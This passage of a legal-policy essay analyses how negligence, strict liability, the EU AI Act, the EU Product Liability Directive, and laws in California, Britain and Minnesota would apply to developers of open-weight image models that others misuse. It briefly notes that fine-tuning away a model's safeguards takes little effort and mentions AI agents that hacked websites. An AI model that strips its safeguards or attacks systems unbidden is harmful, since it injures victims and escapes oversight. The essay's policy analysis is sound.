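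Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. The table shows what the developer would pay in each case, assuming it never promoted misuse.

| Rule | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Nothing | $1 million for the filter |
| Negligence or defective design | Up to $3 million in damages | $1 million for the filter |
| Strict liability | $10 million in damages | $1 million for the filter and $7 million in damages |

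Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a financial reason to build the filter, but inducement does not. The filter cannot prevent $7 million of the harm, which the victims bear under negligence and the developer bears under strict liability.

That difference can decide whether the developer releases the model. If it expects to earn $5 million, it makes $4 million under negligence after paying for the filter, but would lose $3 million under strict liability and so does not release it. If honest users would have gained $20 million from the model, strict liability prevents a release that would have done much more good than harm. If they would have gained only $1 million, the release would not have been worth the damage, and strict liability prevents it while negligence allows it.

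Strict liability would especially burden a developer that gives its model weights away, because the developer captures very little of the benefit they produce. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to other people.

### What a negligence claim would still have to overcome

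The table lists "up to" $3 million because each victim normally has to show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have prevented her injury. The filter prevents only 30% of the harm, so perhaps no individual victim could show that. The developer could be clearly careless and still pay nothing, unless the court relaxed the usual standard of proof.

A court might also decide that the man who made the picture caused the harm, although it is less likely to excuse the developer if his crime was foreseeable. Negligence law often provides little or no compensation for purely financial or emotional injury, the kind the pensioners and the man's colleague suffered. Ramakrishnan would have courts allow such claims when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He would also let a case reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model's behaviour resembles a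 crime or clearly falls short of the safety that people can legitimately expect. This second rule would be harder to apply to an open-weight model that a stranger has retrained, since the developer could say that the stranger caused the behaviour.

For a developer of open weights, the obvious alternative design is to host the model. Suppose hosting would prevent $8 million of the harm but cost $4 million to run and deprive hospitals, researchers and others of $6 million in benefits. It would not be a reasonable alternative, because its total cost of $10 million would exceed the harm it prevented. Hosting would become reasonable if few honest users needed the weights themselves. A court might refuse to make the comparison, though, because a hosted service is arguably a different product, and American judges have been reluctant to condemn a whole category of products.

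### Europe: a third of the computing power

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that, under the Act, fine-tuning a model can create a new one, which could make the person who fine-tuned it a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold at fine-tuning that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

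A typical fine-tune falls far below that. A common estimate of the number of calculations in a training run is:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training text

Training a language model with 70 billion weights on 2 trillion word fragments takes about 8.4 × 10²³ calculations. Someone who modifies the model becomes a provider if they use more than a third of that, or 2.8 × 10²³. Retraining all the weights on 10 million fragments takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, roughly 1/67,000 of the threshold. *Deep Ignorance* describes attacks on its own models that used 300 million fragments, but even that many would take only about 1/2,200 of the threshold for a model of this size.

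The threshold measures effort, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little, so the threshold leaves out nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model for abuse. It does spare the many small businesses that adapt a model for their own use. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected it to cover very few modifiers.

The original developer may also have lighter duties. The Act excuses providers of open-source models from much of the required documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act. A licence like Ergo's, which makes large hosting companies buy a separate contract, would probably not count as open source for this purpose.

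A victim who wants compensation would look instead to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned model for free, but it may cover a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer, which could include the company behind a nudification app.

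The directive would still do little for the victims in these examples. It covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss or invasion of privacy. The pensioners would recover nothing under it, and the colleague would need a diagnosis of psychological harm. Manufacturers also remain responsible for some later defects, such as a missing safety update, only if those defects are still within their control. A developer that publishes its weights and stops maintaining the model is therefore responsible for fewer of these defects than one that keeps hosting it.

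### California and Britain

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm on its own. Defendants can still argue that they were not careless or did not cause the harm. The law matters when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. It changes almost nothing in the fake nude case, where everyone in the chain would blame another person rather than the AI.

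Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. Prosecutors would have to show what the tool was for, but not that its maker wanted any particular child to be abused. Purpose would still matter, but a court could infer it from the training data and the model's behaviour instead of from emails. The offence fits someone who fine-tunes a model on abuse images, but not the developer of a general image model that others misuse. The lawful work most at risk is building such tools to test whether filters catch their output, which would need an exemption.

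### Minnesota's ban on nudification

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* went further in 2026. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person with it, which means adding a realistic intimate part that the original picture did not show. It also bans advertising such a service. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person shown can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

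The act does not mention intent, knowledge or reasonable care. A company with excellent filters violates it if even one prohibited picture gets through, although the act preserves any protection the company has under Section 230. It has no exception for consent, so it appears to cover someone who alters a photograph of himself.

It does exempt tools that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill" from the user. This presumably protects ordinary photo editors, but it may also protect a developer that publishes raw weights, because running and steering the model takes some skill. The developer could also argue that it no longer controls the copies. But the skill has to go into shaping the picture, so knowing how to install a program might not be enough. As with the gun kits in *VanDerStok*, the seller's legal position depends on how much work it leaves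 to the user.

xAI sued in late July, days before the act took effect. It says the ban could cover shirtless men, people in swimwear and satire, and its example is a picture of two heavily built politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The company also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 forbidden images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. The state might never seek that much, but a company deciding whether to offer an image tool has to take the possibility seriously.

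Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the act, mainly because xAI had delayed suing and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The U.S. Justice Department had backed the company (Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the act on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its order is weak evidence of how the judges will finally rule, because it was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)).

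*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) suggests that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. If the court requires knowledge or carelessness, Minnesota could probably fix the act. If it requires proof that the company wanted the images, other states would have little room for liability rules of this kind.

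### Proposals for new rules

Some proposals would replace the intent test in copyright law. In 2007 the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued that courts should replace the *Sony* rule with a test of whether the maker had a reasonable alternative design. They thought Sony would still have won, because the feasible changes to the Betamax would have hurt its lawful users and done little for the studios. For AI, the test could also cover a company's procedures, such as attacking its own model before release or closing repeat offenders' accounts.

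Congress could then protect a developer that met this standard from vicarious liability, which now discourages companies from keeping control over their users. Congress would probably have to act because *Cox* prevents lower courts from adopting the test for contributory liability. Developers would mainly object that safeguards change too fast for a court to determine, years later, what was feasible on the day of release. Companies might also avoid inventing safeguards because they would then have to use them.

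Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different bargain. Government-authorised private bodies would certify AI companies that volunteered and met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse could not bring tort claims against the certified companies. The man's colleague would then depend entirely on the certifier having set a good standard. Ball had earlier suggested that AI companies and their customers should divide risk by contract, and a reader of his newsletter raised a related objection, that an injured outsider has no contract with the developer.

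Open-weight developers might find it hard to qualify, because Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests, which he acknowledges they often cannot do. He thinks the benefits of open models currently outweigh their added risks, and leaves the problem unresolved. Companies would have a good reason to host their models if certifiers required monitoring, but if certifiers waived it, a developer could publish its weights and be protected from the claims that followed.

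Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who modify models. Regulating all of them would burden a large and varied group, many of whom know too little about the original model to test it properly. The original developer has more money and information but cannot predict every change, and might respond to strict duties by forbidding useful modifications. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and some legal duties on the original developer to reduce the risks from modification. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible for companies, but a duty to test or report would have little effect on anonymous individuals.

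US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. On 1 October 2026, Roll Call described his bill as forthcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so it is easier to prove than intent but harder than negligence. The bill responds to AI agents that hacked websites and companies, and it may not cover someone who uses a model to make a picture or a scam letter. Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, while several Republicans on the subcommittee worried about falling behind China.

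Senators were also discussing a duty of care that would not depend on a victim suing. Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

That would address a weakness that Ramakrishnan finds in every form of tort liability, including the negligence rule he favours. A developer that investigates its model's dangers may produce the evidence that later causes it to lose in court, so the threat of lawsuits discourages research that everyone else relies on. He concludes that government bodies or credible independent experts need the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

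### Which rules would reach a developer that gives up control

The table shows how these rules apply to a developer that publishes the weights of a general image model, never promotes misuse and leaves no evidence of its intent.

| Rule | Would it reach the developer? | Lawful activity it would burden |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence or defective design | Yes, if a worthwhile safeguard was missing and the victim can prove it mattered | Releases whose benefits a jury underrates |
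| General strict liability | Yes | Free and research releases, even careful ones |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but with lighter duties if the model is open source, and no damages for victims | Documentation work; large-scale retraining by other companies |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Perhaps, if the release is commercial and the model defective | Open-source releases by companies |
| California's AB 316 | It removes one defence, which this developer would not need | Very little |
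| Britain's proposed offence | No | Building tools to test filters |
| Minnesota's ban | Doubtful | Swimwear, satire and nude pictures that the subject agreed to |
| Hawley's bill | Doubtful, since it is aimed at hacking | Risky but useful work on AI agents |

Negligence and defective design fit this developer's conduct better than the narrower statutes do. A victim can base either claim on the decision to publish, which the developer made while it still had full control, so losing control afterwards is no defence. Under Minnesota's ban, by contrast, a company can reduce its exposure by keeping less control or by supplying something less finished, leaving the riskiest step to an app company that may be harder to find.

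None of these rules would produce compensation from a decentralised group whose members are anonymous or have no money. A duty to test a model and report the results before release would be more likely to work, because a regulator may still be able to find the organisers at that stage.
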